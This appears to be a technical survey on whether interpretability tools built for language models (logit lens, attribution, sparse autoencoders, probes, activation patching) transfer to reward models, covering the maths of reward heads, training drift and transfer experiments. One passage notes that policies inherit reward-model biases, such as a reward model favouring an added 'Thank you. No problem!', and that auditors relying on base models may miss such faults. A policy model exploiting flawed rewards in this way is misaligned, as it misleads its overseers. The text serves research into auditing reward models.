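# Transferring interpretability methods from language models to reward models

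## How a language model becomes a reward model, and what could transfer

A reward model, sometimes called a preference model, is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers train it to predict which responses people would prefer. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. People judge too slowly to do all the scoring, so developers collect a fixed set of human comparisons, perhaps 100,000, to train the reward model, then use the reward model to score new responses.

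Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and the two have nearly the same structure. Researchers have developed most of the current tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its output, on language models. They have therefore expected the tools, and perhaps some of the results, to carry over to reward models.

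### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current language models are decoder transformers, which process a sequence of tokens from left to right. The computation at each position can use only that position and earlier ones. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is written d_model. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model, has a d_model of 4,096 and 32 layers.

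Each layer has two components, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. At each token, it computes a set of weights over the tokens so far and brings in a weighted mix of their contents. The MLP works on each position separately, multiplying the vector by one matrix, applying a nonlinear function and multiplying the result by a second matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, and MLPs as often transforming features and retrieving facts.

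Neither component overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and this running total is the residual stream. If $h_0$ is the vector for a token at the start, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what attention and the MLP add at layer $k$, then after layer $\ell$ the residual stream is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

Much interpretability work relies on this sum because it lets researchers estimate how much each component contributed. The sum leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step in transformers. Barez and colleagues approximate this step, for any one input, as a multiplier that reweights the terms.

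After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one number (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. $W_U$ is the token head, and everything before it is the backbone.

It is harder to say what the residual stream holds, because single neurons tend to respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. Researchers now look for features instead, which are often directions in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure whose activation is both "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the presence of some concept. A feature could keep one of these two properties in a reward model and lose the other.

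### Swapping the head

To make a reward model, developers copy the backbone and throw away the token head. In its place they put a reward head. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the change by the shapes of the two parts: a matrix of d_model by vocabulary size gives way to one of d_model by 1. The new part is a single vector of weights, $w_r$, and the score of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

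$$r(x,y) = w_r^\top h(x,y),$$

where $h(x,y)$ is the final residual stream at the last token. (Some models add a constant.) Developers use the last token because it is the only position whose computation can draw on the whole prompt and the whole response.

The seven-billion-parameter model that Riggs and Brinkmann studied has a width of roughly 4,096 and a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. At those dimensions, the token head holds about 205 million weights and the reward head holds 4,096. Replacing the token head with the reward head therefore removes around 3 per cent of the network and leaves the other 97 per cent unchanged, at least until training starts.

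The training data are comparisons: a prompt, a response that people chose and a response that they rejected. The usual loss, which training tries to make small, comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write it, for one comparison, as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

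with $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that people prefer the first response.

Suppose the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The gap is 1, the predicted probability is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 50 points to the score of every response to a given prompt would not change the loss. A score on its own therefore has no fixed meaning, and a researcher explaining a reward model has to explain score differences between responses to the same prompt.

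After each comparison, the size of the correction is one minus the predicted probability, which in this example is 0.27 if the model had the order right and 0.73 if it had it wrong. Training usually applies these corrections to the backbone as well as the head, so a finished reward model differs from its base model (the language model it started from) in two ways. The new head is a known change whose consequences follow from algebra, but the drift in the backbone's weights isn't known in advance, so researchers have to measure it.

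Razin and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about assuming that the two networks behave alike inside because they have so much in common. They compared the ordinary reward model with an "implicit" one, which keeps the token head and scores a response by the logarithm of how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the original (times a constant). Both kinds started from the same language models, trained on the same data with the same loss, and differed only in how the network's output became a score. Across six language models of one to eight billion parameters, the implicit kind was less robust when the test responses were paraphrases or translations, but it did as well or better on mathematics and code.

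Their explanation is that, during training, an ordinary reward model's score changes mainly through the hidden representations of responses, while an implicit one is more sensitive to the particular tokens. This gives reasons both for and against expecting transfer. A small difference at the output changed which cues the trained network relied on, so starting from the same backbone guarantees little about the trained network. But generalisation in the ordinary design, which has a scalar head, depends on how the backbone already arranges responses, and interpretability work on the base model describes that arrangement.

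### The tools

Five tools account for most of the evidence on reward models so far.

The logit lens applies the token head to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. For example, a researcher multiplies the residual stream after layer 10 by $W_U$, as though the network ended there, and checks which next tokens score highest. Repeating this at every layer shows where in the network the final prediction forms.

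Attribution splits the logit of any token into one amount per component. This is possible because the final residual stream is the sum of what the components added, and the token head is linear. The amounts count only direct contributions, so an early layer that matters because later layers build on its output can get an amount close to zero.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one internal activation from the first run into the second, and measures how the output changes. Patching intervenes on the network, so it supports causal claims in a way that attribution does not. It also takes more compute, because each activation tested requires a separate run.

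A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. It learns a large dictionary of directions, for example 32,000 for a residual stream about 4,000 wide, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries. Researchers then read the texts on which an entry is active and label it, for example as "apologies" or "web addresses". According to Barez and colleagues, by mid-2024 researchers could use SAEs to extract features from models with billions of parameters.

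Probing is an older method in which researchers train a simple classifier, usually linear, to predict some property of the text from a layer's activations. It was especially popular between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to find many kinds of information in networks. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

In *reward-lens*, a paper presenting a software library for reward models, Nadaf (2026) argues that the standard tools all end in a projection onto the token head, and that replacing the head "silently breaks each primitive". This is true of the logit lens and attribution, because both multiply by $W_U$. It looks overstated for SAEs and probes. Researchers train an SAE to reconstruct activations, and they use the token head only if they choose to describe an entry by the tokens it makes more likely. Probes need only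 activations and labels. The danger for SAEs and probes is drift in the backbone.

### Where the expectation came from

An early written version of the expectation appears in *200 COP in MI*, the reinforcement learning instalment of Neel Nanda's series on 200 open problems in interpretability. Nanda, an interpretability researcher who works mainly on language models, published it between 28 December 2022, when the series began, and 12 February 2023, when another post linked to it. In Problem 8.12, he asks whether anyone can "get any traction" on the reward model behind a language model trained with RLHF. He knew of little work on the question and expected "a lot of low hanging fruit". He suggested starting by typing in text and seeing how the scores behave.

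Nanda expected easy results because hardly anyone had looked. He argued that systems trained by reinforcement learning are neural networks, so "the same kind of techniques should work on them", but said nothing about reward models inheriting their features from language models. He also expected such systems to be harder to reverse-engineer than ordinary networks, wanted to know how far the field's lessons transfer, and warned that reinforcement learning lay outside his expertise.

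After SAEs had given good results on language models, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues briefly tried to extend them to what they called reward models learned during RLHF, using two small Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters. They first picked out layers of the fine-tuned language model likely to be involved in modelling reward. So they were looking for traces of the reward inside the policy, and the separate network that assigns scores was still largely unexamined.

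Riggs and Brinkmann made the stronger claim in July 2024, when they trained SAEs directly on a reward model. They claimed that most of the features were "already learned in pretraining", the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. On this view, preference training uses existing concepts for scoring. They immediately called this an unsubstantiated hypothesis, and their project did not set out to test it. A test would have required a comparison with the base model, but they trained SAEs only on the reward model.

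The post also qualifies the hypothesis, saying that the features "might change a bit" or combine with one another differently. An SAE trained on the base model should still work on the reward model if the feature directions hardly move, but it may be useless if they move a lot, even if all the concepts survive. And if the features combine differently, someone could identify every one of them correctly and still be wrong about what raises the score.

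### Three meanings of "transfer"

These possibilities come apart because the word "transfer" covers three different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The first is procedure transfer, in which researchers can run the same method from scratch on the reward model. *SAFER* (2025), for example, applies SAEs to reward model activations and ranks the features by how differently they activate on chosen and rejected responses in safety data. SAEs and probes can be trained on any network's activations, but it is an open question whether the results are any good. To use the logit lens or attribution, researchers first have to choose a replacement for $W_U$.

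Tool transfer is a stronger condition, under which an SAE, probe or direction trained on the language model still works in the reward model without retraining. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) depends on it, because it builds a frozen SAE trained on a language model into a reward model. Researchers can test tool transfer by measuring, for example, how accurately the SAE reconstructs the reward model's activations. They also need to check that the labels on the SAE's entries still fit. An entry that used to respond to apologies might now respond to polite text in general, and researchers would not see this change in the reconstruction error.

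Finding transfer is about whether a conclusion drawn from a language model still holds in a reward model built from it. For example, Barez and colleagues report that researchers have found a direction in the residual stream of language models that steers the model towards or away from refusing a request. A reward model only scores refusals that some other model wrote, so the finding first needs translating, perhaps into the claim that the same direction is active on refusals and that pushing along it changes the score. These two parts match the two halves of the definition of a feature, and the first could hold without the second. The direction might still mark refusals but have no effect on the score, so a probe would pass where an intervention failed. Barez and colleagues also point out that, even in the original language model, a direction that steers refusal need not be the only way,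 or the complete way, in which the model represents it.

None of the three guarantees the next. An SAE trained on the base model could reconstruct a reward model's activations almost perfectly even if the score depended on features that hardly mattered for predicting text. Conversely, fine-tuning could rotate the whole activation space, which would break every old probe but leave every conclusion about the structure of the computation true.

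### What depends on the answer

The policy learns from the reward model's scores, so it also learns the mistakes in them. It can pick up only the preferences that its own responses trigger, so "exactly" is too strong when Nadaf writes that a policy inherits a reward model's wrong preferences "exactly, often amplified". Riggs and Brinkmann wanted to confirm that the features developers mean to reward, such as honesty, raise the score and that sycophancy does not. The model they examined gave a plain factual answer a higher score when they added "Thank you. No problem!" to it. If findings from the base model transferred reliably, an auditor could learn much of this before the reward model was trained. Otherwise, an auditor who relies on the base model may clear a reward model that has the fault they were looking for.

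Transfer could also save computing time, though how much depends on the tool. Nadaf timed the methods on an eight-billion-parameter reward model with 32 layers, using one Nvidia A100 processor. The reward-model version of the logit lens took about 5 seconds for a pair of responses, attribution about 10 seconds, and patching every attention and MLP component about 30 minutes. Training an SAE on a single layer took between 8 and 24 hours. At that rate, covering all 32 layers would take 11 to 32 days, not including the time to label features, and the training would have to be repeated for the next reward model. Riggs wrote that the initial effort would have been too great to attempt the project if Brinkmann had not trained the SAEs. Public collections of SAEs already exist for some language models, among them Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. If those SAEs still work after preference training,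 one set could serve every reward model that developers build on the same base model.

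## What replacing the output layer changes in the mathematics

Because the final residual stream is a sum of what the components added, its dot product with the reward head is a sum as well:

$$r = w_r^\top h + b = w_r^\top h_0 + \sum_{k} \big(w_r^\top a_k + w_r^\top m_k\big) + b.$$

Here $b$ is the constant that some models add, and the formula omits the final layer norm for now. Every term is in the same units as the score. A 32-layer model has 64 terms for its attention and MLP components, one for the embedding and one for $b$, and these sum exactly to the score.

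Researchers who study language models use the same identity. If $u_s$ is the vector of weights that $W_U$ holds for token $s$, the logit of that token is $u_s^\top h$. They usually try to explain the difference between two logits, for example why a model favours "Paris" over "Rome", because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were. The difference splits in the same way:

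$$(u_s-u_t)^\top h = (u_s-u_t)^\top h_0 + \sum_{k} \big((u_s-u_t)^\top a_k + (u_s-u_t)^\top m_k\big).$$

Both formulas project each component's output onto a fixed vector. Only the vector differs, but that is enough to reverse a conclusion.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has one layer and a three-dimensional residual stream. For some input, the embedding is (1, 0, 0), attention adds (1, 0, 2) and the MLP adds (0, 3, 1), so the final residual stream is (2, 3, 3). The reward head is $w_r$ = (0.5, −1, 1), and the difference between two token vectors is (1, 1, −1).

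| Component | Output | Contribution to the score | Contribution to the token difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Attention | (1, 0, 2) | 2.5 | −1 |
| MLP | (0, 3, 1) | −2 | 2 |
| Total | (2, 3, 3) | 1 | 2 |

Attention is the main reason the score is positive, and the MLP lowers it. For the token difference, these roles are reversed. The backbone weights are unchanged in this example, so drift can't explain the reversal. The same procedure works on both models, but assuming that the MLP's positive contribution in the language model carries over to the reward model would give the wrong sign.

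The numbers are contrived, and in a real network the two columns could agree. How well they agree depends partly on the angle between $w_r$ and the token difference. But two unrelated vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, and then one column gives very little information about the other.

The same substitution works for the other tools built on projection. For the logit lens, a researcher takes the dot product of $w_r$ with the running total after each component. In the example, this gives 0.5 after the embedding, 3 after attention and 1 at the end, while the token difference gives 1, 0 and 2 at the same points.

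For a sparse autoencoder, write the residual stream as a sum of dictionary directions $d_i$ with activations $f_i$, plus a fixed offset $d_0$ and an error $\varepsilon$. The score becomes

$$r = \sum_i f_i\,(w_r^\top d_i) + w_r^\top d_0 + w_r^\top \varepsilon + b.$$

The number $w_r^\top d_i$ is how much one unit of feature $i$ adds to the score. Nadaf points out that a researcher can compute it for the whole dictionary without running the reward model. Like attribution, it counts only direct contributions, which is a serious gap if the SAE comes from an early layer. It also leaves out the SAE's error term, which can affect the score more than its size suggests. For example, if an SAE rebuilds (2, 3, 3) as (2, 3, 2.5), the score drops from 1 to 0.5, even though the vector has lost only about 1 per cent of its squared length.

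Although the formulas match, comparing two tokens in a language model involves one hidden state, while comparing two responses in a reward model involves two. The quantity to explain in a reward model is $w_r^\top(h^+ - h^-)$, where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the final states for the chosen and rejected responses, and computing it takes two runs of the network. The constant $b$ cancels. The embedding term also cancels in models such as Llama, which put no position information into the embedding, provided both responses end in the same token. They usually do, because developers often take the score from a special end-of-sequence token, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method.

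### The final layer norm

Transformers rescale the residual stream just before the output layer. Llama models do this by dividing the vector by its root mean square and then multiplying each coordinate by a learned constant. A researcher can fold the learned constants into $w_r$, but the division is harder to handle because the divisor depends on the input.

For a single response, every contribution is divided by the same number. In the example that number is about 2.71, so the score falls from 1 to 0.37 and the three contributions shrink in proportion, keeping their signs and ranking.

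The norm can't be ignored when comparing two responses, because each response has its own divisor. Suppose the chosen response ended at (2, 3, 3) and the rejected one at (4, 6, 6), which is twice as large. Without the norm, the rejected response appears to score twice as high. With the norm, the two scores are equal and there is no preference to explain. The problem arises because the reward model compares scores from two hidden states. It doesn't occur when comparing two tokens at one position in a language model, since both scores come from the same hidden state.

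The lens is also sensitive to whether the researcher applies the norm at every depth. Doing so changes the readings in the example from 0.5, 3 and 1 to 0.87, 1.84 and 0.37. The reading after the embedding goes from half the final score to more than twice the final score.

Nadaf leaves the norm out of the projections but keeps it in the network's own computation of the score, calling this "the price of a tractable linear story". In the models Nadaf tested, the depth at which a preference formed was about the same with or without the norm in the projections. But Nadaf also says that the contributions should add up to the model's own score to floating-point precision, which seems unlikely if the projections skip a division that the model performs. Anyone using attribution on pairs should divide each response's contributions by that response's own divisor before subtracting.

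### Which tools need an output layer

Nadaf's claim that a reward head "silently breaks each primitive" looks different once the tools are sorted by what they require from the output.

| Tool | What it needs from the output | What changes for a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Training an SAE, training a probe | Nothing | Nothing |
| Activation patching | Any single number | The score replaces the logit difference |
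| Logit lens, attribution, SAE feature scores | A linear output layer | $w_r$ replaces the token vectors |
| Labelling features by the tokens they promote, describing activations in words | A token head | The researcher has to borrow one |

Patching is arguably easier in reward models. A researcher patching a language model has to construct two inputs that differ in the right way, whereas preference data already come in pairs. Nadaf makes this point and calls reward models easier to interpret than language models in several structural respects, which is in tension with the claim that every tool breaks.

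Pairs create a problem for patching because the two responses usually differ in length. Nadaf's code overwrites the target's activations with the source's only at positions that both responses have. If the source response is shorter, the last token of the target keeps its own activation. The score depends on the last layer only through that token, so patching the last layer's MLP would show no effect, however much the MLP contributes to the score.

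The tools that depend on a token head are those that describe activations in words. One example is the activation oracle, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in *Activation Oracles* (2025). It is a language model trained to answer questions about another network's activations, such as whether the text behind them is positive in tone. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the oracle as usually a lightly fine-tuned copy of the network under study, with that network's activations inserted at reserved places in the oracle's prompt. A copy of a reward model could not write an answer because it has no token head.

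Only the oracle has to produce words, so a researcher could make it from the base model and insert activations from the reward model. The oracle would have learned from the base model's activations, so the quality of its answers would depend on how well it transfers to the reward model's. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides some precedent in fine-tuned language models. It trained an oracle on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gave it the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, taken halfway through the network. The oracle worked well in ordinary use, scoring between 84 and 93 per cent on three classification tasks that it had not trained on, where guessing would score 50.

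Such descriptions need checking, though. In the same paper's control analysis, 40 per cent of the Qwen model's verbalisations for other target words still mentioned "book". Oracles can also fail to report particular concepts, which is the subject of *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*.

Only the tools that need a token head stop working, and for the logit lens and attribution it is enough to replace the base model's unembedding matrix $W_U$ with the reward head's weights. Leaving $W_U$ in place raises no error, because the matrix still has the right width and the multiplication still returns a list of tokens, but the reward model no longer uses that matrix. Nadaf notes that TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, also has the token head built into its main functions.

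The substitution loses information, which the table doesn't show. The logit lens returns a ranking of the whole vocabulary at each layer, so a researcher can notice a word they weren't looking for. With $w_r$ it returns one number per layer, which can show that the preference appears late in the network but not what the preference is about. Setting the norm aside, any change to the residual stream perpendicular to $w_r$ also doesn't change the score, and in a model 4,096 wide such changes span 4,095 dimensions. Much of what the base model represents could therefore survive to the last layer without directly affecting the score.

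### What the score leaves undetermined

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so a separate constant $c(x)$ can be added to the scores for each prompt $x$ without changing the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, states this as a proposition. Two reward models could therefore rank the answers the same way in every collected comparison but differ on whether answers to a medical question score higher than answers to a coding question.

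Developers who need a fixed zero have to set it by hand. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers chose a bias that gave human-written demonstrations an average score of 0 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). This bias is one constant for the whole model, so it doesn't change the variation from prompt to prompt.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found large variation between prompts in the scores of six reward models with seven to eight billion parameters. On HelpSteer2, a set of responses that people had rated for helpfulness, differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 per cent of the variance in the models' scores. The estimate for the human ratings of the same responses was about zero. Three of the six models were trained on ratings rather than comparisons, and a loss on ratings penalises a wrong prompt constant, so the Bradley-Terry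 loss's failure to penalise one can't explain all of the variation.

A probe trained to predict raw scores can explain much of their variance without capturing anything about response quality. If differences between prompts account for half the variance, a probe could explain that half using only information about the prompt. Searching for the SAE features that correlate best with the score has the same weakness. Comparing responses to the same prompt removes the problem.

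The prompt-level part of the score still holds some information about quality. On HelpSteer, an older dataset in which human ratings do vary between prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used each model to pick the top-scoring 30 per cent of responses across all prompts. They then subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from separately generated responses, and picked again. This kept the ranking within each prompt the same, but the average human rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. In a model trained only on comparisons, the loss can't have supervised this information directly, so it presumably comes from the base model or is a side effect of learning the comparisons.

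Keeping the token head wouldn't determine the reward's additive constant either. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) treats the difference between two language models' log probabilities as an implicit reward, which is also defined only up to a term that depends on the prompt.

The score is also undetermined at earlier tokens, because the reward head uses only the last one. A researcher can multiply the hidden state at any earlier token by $w_r$ and plot a "score so far" across the response, but training places no direct constraint on those values. A language model's training loss normally covers the prediction at every position, so a logit in the middle of a sentence is trained as directly as one at the end. In a reward model, earlier tokens affect the score only through what attention carries to the last position, so whatever the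 final layer adds at earlier positions has no effect on the score.

### Why the backbone moves

So far the backbone has stayed as it was. To see how training changes it, write $\Delta$ for the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and differentiate the loss:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h^+} = -\sigma(-\Delta)\,w_r, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h^-} = \sigma(-\Delta)\,w_r, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_r} = -\sigma(-\Delta)\,(h^+-h^-).$$

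The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is one minus the predicted probability of the response the human chose. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the hidden state of the chosen response along $w_r$ and that of the rejected response in the opposite direction. It also turns $w_r$ towards the chosen state minus the rejected state.

$w_r$ is usually initialized randomly. With the head from the worked example and a gap of 1, the push on the chosen response is 0.27 × (0.5, −1, 1), or about (0.13, −0.27, 0.27). Training lowers the second coordinate in chosen responses because the head happened to start with a weight of −1 there, not necessarily because a high value indicates a worse response. In a model 4,096 wide, the cosine between a random vector and any particular direction is typically about 1/64 in magnitude, so even if the base model already had a direction for response quality, the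 first pushes would be nearly orthogonal to it. The head improves during training, but no term in the loss returns the backbone to its earlier state.

Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model has a better starting point, because the gradient at a hidden state is a weighted mix of token vectors, which pretraining has already fitted to the hidden states.

At any moment in training, the gradient at the final state lies along a single line, but the drift can still occur in more than one direction. This is because earlier layers receive the gradient after it has passed back through the layers above them, which change it differently for each input.

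*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) finds that the size of the gradient with respect to the weights also depends on how far apart the two responses' hidden states are. Both responses pass through the same weights, so when their hidden states are close, their contributions to the gradient nearly cancel. For the head, the size of the gradient is exactly proportional to the distance between the two states. For the backbone, the distance gives only an upper bound, which relies on a smoothness assumption. The paper's measurements are consistent with that bound, since among pairs on which the model was equally wrong, those further apart produced larger gradients.

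On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, Xie and colleagues found the smallest distances between paired responses and the weakest gradients in the reasoning category, where a correct solution may differ from a wrong one by a single step. Safety pairs, such as a refusal and a harmful answer, were much further apart. This suggests that preference training may change a base model's features unevenly, affecting those that separate refusal from compliance more than those that separate sound code from subtly broken code, though Xie and colleagues measured gradients and did not examine features.

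### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how a poorly initialized head affects a good backbone. Its theory uses a two-layer linear network trained on squared error, in which a matrix $B$ maps the input to features and a vector $v$ maps the features to an output. The rows of the gradient for $B$ are linear combinations of the training inputs, so training does not change the features of an input perpendicular to all of them. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of familiar inputs but not those of unfamiliar ones, and the same head must then work with both. The paper calls this feature distortion.

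"Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" proves a lower bound on a fine-tuned model's error on unfamiliar inputs. The bound grows as the starting head gets further from the ideal one, and it holds throughout training, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. The paper also proves that the problem disappears in the special case where the pretrained features are perfect and the developer first trains the head on a frozen backbone, then trains the whole model.

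"Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" tests this idea on image classifiers. Averaged over ten tests with unfamiliar images, full fine-tuning reached 59.3 per cent accuracy and training only the head reached 66.2 per cent, although full fine-tuning did better on familiar images. Training the head first and then the whole network reached 68.9 per cent. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning also did better than training only the head on unfamiliar images, so the advantage of training only the head depends on good pretrained features.

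The distance that features move during fine-tuning is the most useful measurement for anyone hoping to reuse an SAE. On one dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning from a random head moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The features of familiar images moved more, as the theory predicts, but the difference was small. In the linear model, the features of a truly unfamiliar input would not have moved at all. When the head was trained first, the distances were nearly twenty times smaller, at 0.0011 and 0.0009.

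If reward model training changes activations more on inputs like its training data than on other inputs, then testing an SAE only on ordinary web text could be misleading. An SAE trained on the original language model could work well on that text and still fail on prompts with responses, which are what the reward model was trained on.

Kumar and colleagues' theory counts two backbones as equivalent if one is a rotation of the other, since a new head can undo the rotation. A stored SAE or probe can't undo it, so it may fail even on features the theory counts as undistorted. The distances they measured count rotation as a change, so they are the better guide to whether stored tools can be reused.

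### Keeping the token head

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, took this theory to reward models. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps the base model's token head and adds a reward head beside it, so that both take the same hidden states as input. Training minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}},$$

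where the first loss is the Bradley-Terry loss and the second rewards the token head for generating text well. They tried three versions of the text loss. The simplest, which makes the chosen responses more probable, was the most stable, and they adopted it as the default. The weight $\alpha$ is only 0.01.

They compared this with an ordinary reward model and with a frozen one, in which only the head is trained. All three started from Gemma 2B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. The figures below are the percentages of human choices that each model predicted correctly. The models were trained on data from Unified-Feedback but not from the other two test sets.

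| Training pairs | Model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| | Ordinary | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

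With 8,000 pairs, the ordinary model did worse than the frozen one on HHH-Alignment, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign of distorted features. This is weak evidence because the two models were level on MT-Bench, and with more data the ordinary model did better on every test. GRM's advantage over the ordinary model is more consistent. Distortion would explain that advantage, but so would the simpler possibility that the extra loss prevents overfitting, a benefit Yang and colleagues also list.

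GRM is attractive for interpretability because it keeps a working token head. The original logit lens should therefore remain usable, as should labels based on promoted tokens. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test whether these methods still work.

Their method also regularizes hidden states only indirectly, through an extra loss on the text that the token head would produce. Nothing penalizes moving the hidden states away from those of the base model, so they could shift in any way that doesn't affect the token head's output, or together with the token head if it is also being trained. An existing SAE might then fail on a GRM that still writes fluent text. The default GRM also uses a small nonlinear network as its reward head, so it has no single $w_r$, and the decomposition at the start of this section doesn't apply. Yang and colleagues also built a version with a linear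 head, which scored higher on average on RewardBench in most of their comparisons.

### Frozen, low-rank and full training

How much of this matters for a given reward model depends on which weights its developer trained. If the backbone was frozen, its activations are identical to the base model's on the same input, so an SAE has the same reconstruction error and a probe makes the same predictions. Conclusions about what the backbone represents also carry over, but conclusions about what drives the output may not, as the worked example showed with a frozen backbone.

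Freezing the backbone and training only the head lowers accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' results on Unified-Feedback, the frozen model predicted about 64 per cent of choices with 400,000 training pairs, hardly more than with 8,000, while the ordinary model rose from 66 to 72 per cent. More data didn't help the frozen model because its accuracy was limited by what the head could extract from the last hidden state. This counts against the simplest version of Riggs and Brinkmann's idea that preference training mostly uses existing features. But the base model might contain the missing information at an earlier layer or token without carrying it to the last one, in which case training the backbone would move it there.

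Many developers take a middle course called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. They keep each original weight matrix fixed and train a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. Yang and colleagues used a rank of 32 in their main experiments. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Each correction can change its matrix's output in at most 32 directions.

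LoRA limits the number of directions in which each weight matrix can change, but not the size of the change, so the old tools may still work poorly. A network has many corrected matrices, and the nonlinear steps between them spread the effects further. The poor result on HHH-Alignment with 8,000 pairs is a reason for caution, since Yang and colleagues used LoRA in their main experiments. Because LoRA keeps the original weights, a researcher can switch the corrections off and recover the base model's backbone exactly, which allows a clean comparison.

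Full training also removes the limit on directions. Yang and colleagues used it for an eight-billion-parameter GRM based on Llama 3, which scored 87.0 on RewardBench, against 84.7 for an ordinary reward model with the same base and data. Because full training overfits more easily, they trained for one epoch. They also used a learning rate one-fifth of that in the LoRA runs. Both choices would tend to reduce drift, so full training does not necessarily move the activations further than LoRA does.

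A developer who wanted the base model's tools to keep working could use Kumar and colleagues' method of training the head alone before unfreezing the rest. The first updates to the backbone would then follow a direction that already separates chosen from rejected responses. In image classifiers, features moved nearly twenty times less with this method. Kumar and colleagues did not test it on language models, where a reward model's head trained on a frozen backbone starts from a much weaker 64 per cent accuracy.

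## Comparisons of language models before and after fine-tuning

Reward training is likely to change the backbone, but we can't work out from the algebra how much it changes or whether an SAE or probe trained on the original model would still work. Researchers have measured both in chat models, which are closely related to reward models. Developers make a chat model by fine-tuning a pretrained language model, called its base model, to follow instructions and hold conversations. Fine-tuning changes the backbone, but the model keeps its token head, so a missing output layer can't be the reason an old tool fails.

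### Swapping sparse autoencoders

According to Tsatsos's *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs in 2024 on the base versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B and applied them to the corresponding chat models. For comparison, they also trained an SAE on each chat model. They trained all the SAEs on residual stream activations from a middle layer, using text from the Pile, a large general text dataset.

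They scored the SAEs in two ways. Variance explained measures how close the reconstruction is to the original activation. For loss recovered, they replaced the activation with the reconstruction and measured how well the network still predicted the next token. Mistral's chat model had a loss of 1.70 when unmodified and 10.37 when they set the activation to zero. With the base SAE's reconstruction, the loss was 1.80, so the SAE recovered 8.57 of the 8.67 increase, or 98.85 per cent.

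| Chat model | SAE trained on | Loss recovered (%) | Variance explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Chat model | 99.01 | 69.2 |
| | Base model | 98.85 | 60.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat model | 95.75 | 76.1 |
| | Base model | 97.64 | 59.2 |
| Gemma v1 2B | Chat model | 99.40 | 79.1 |
| | Base model | 25.32 | −1,499 |

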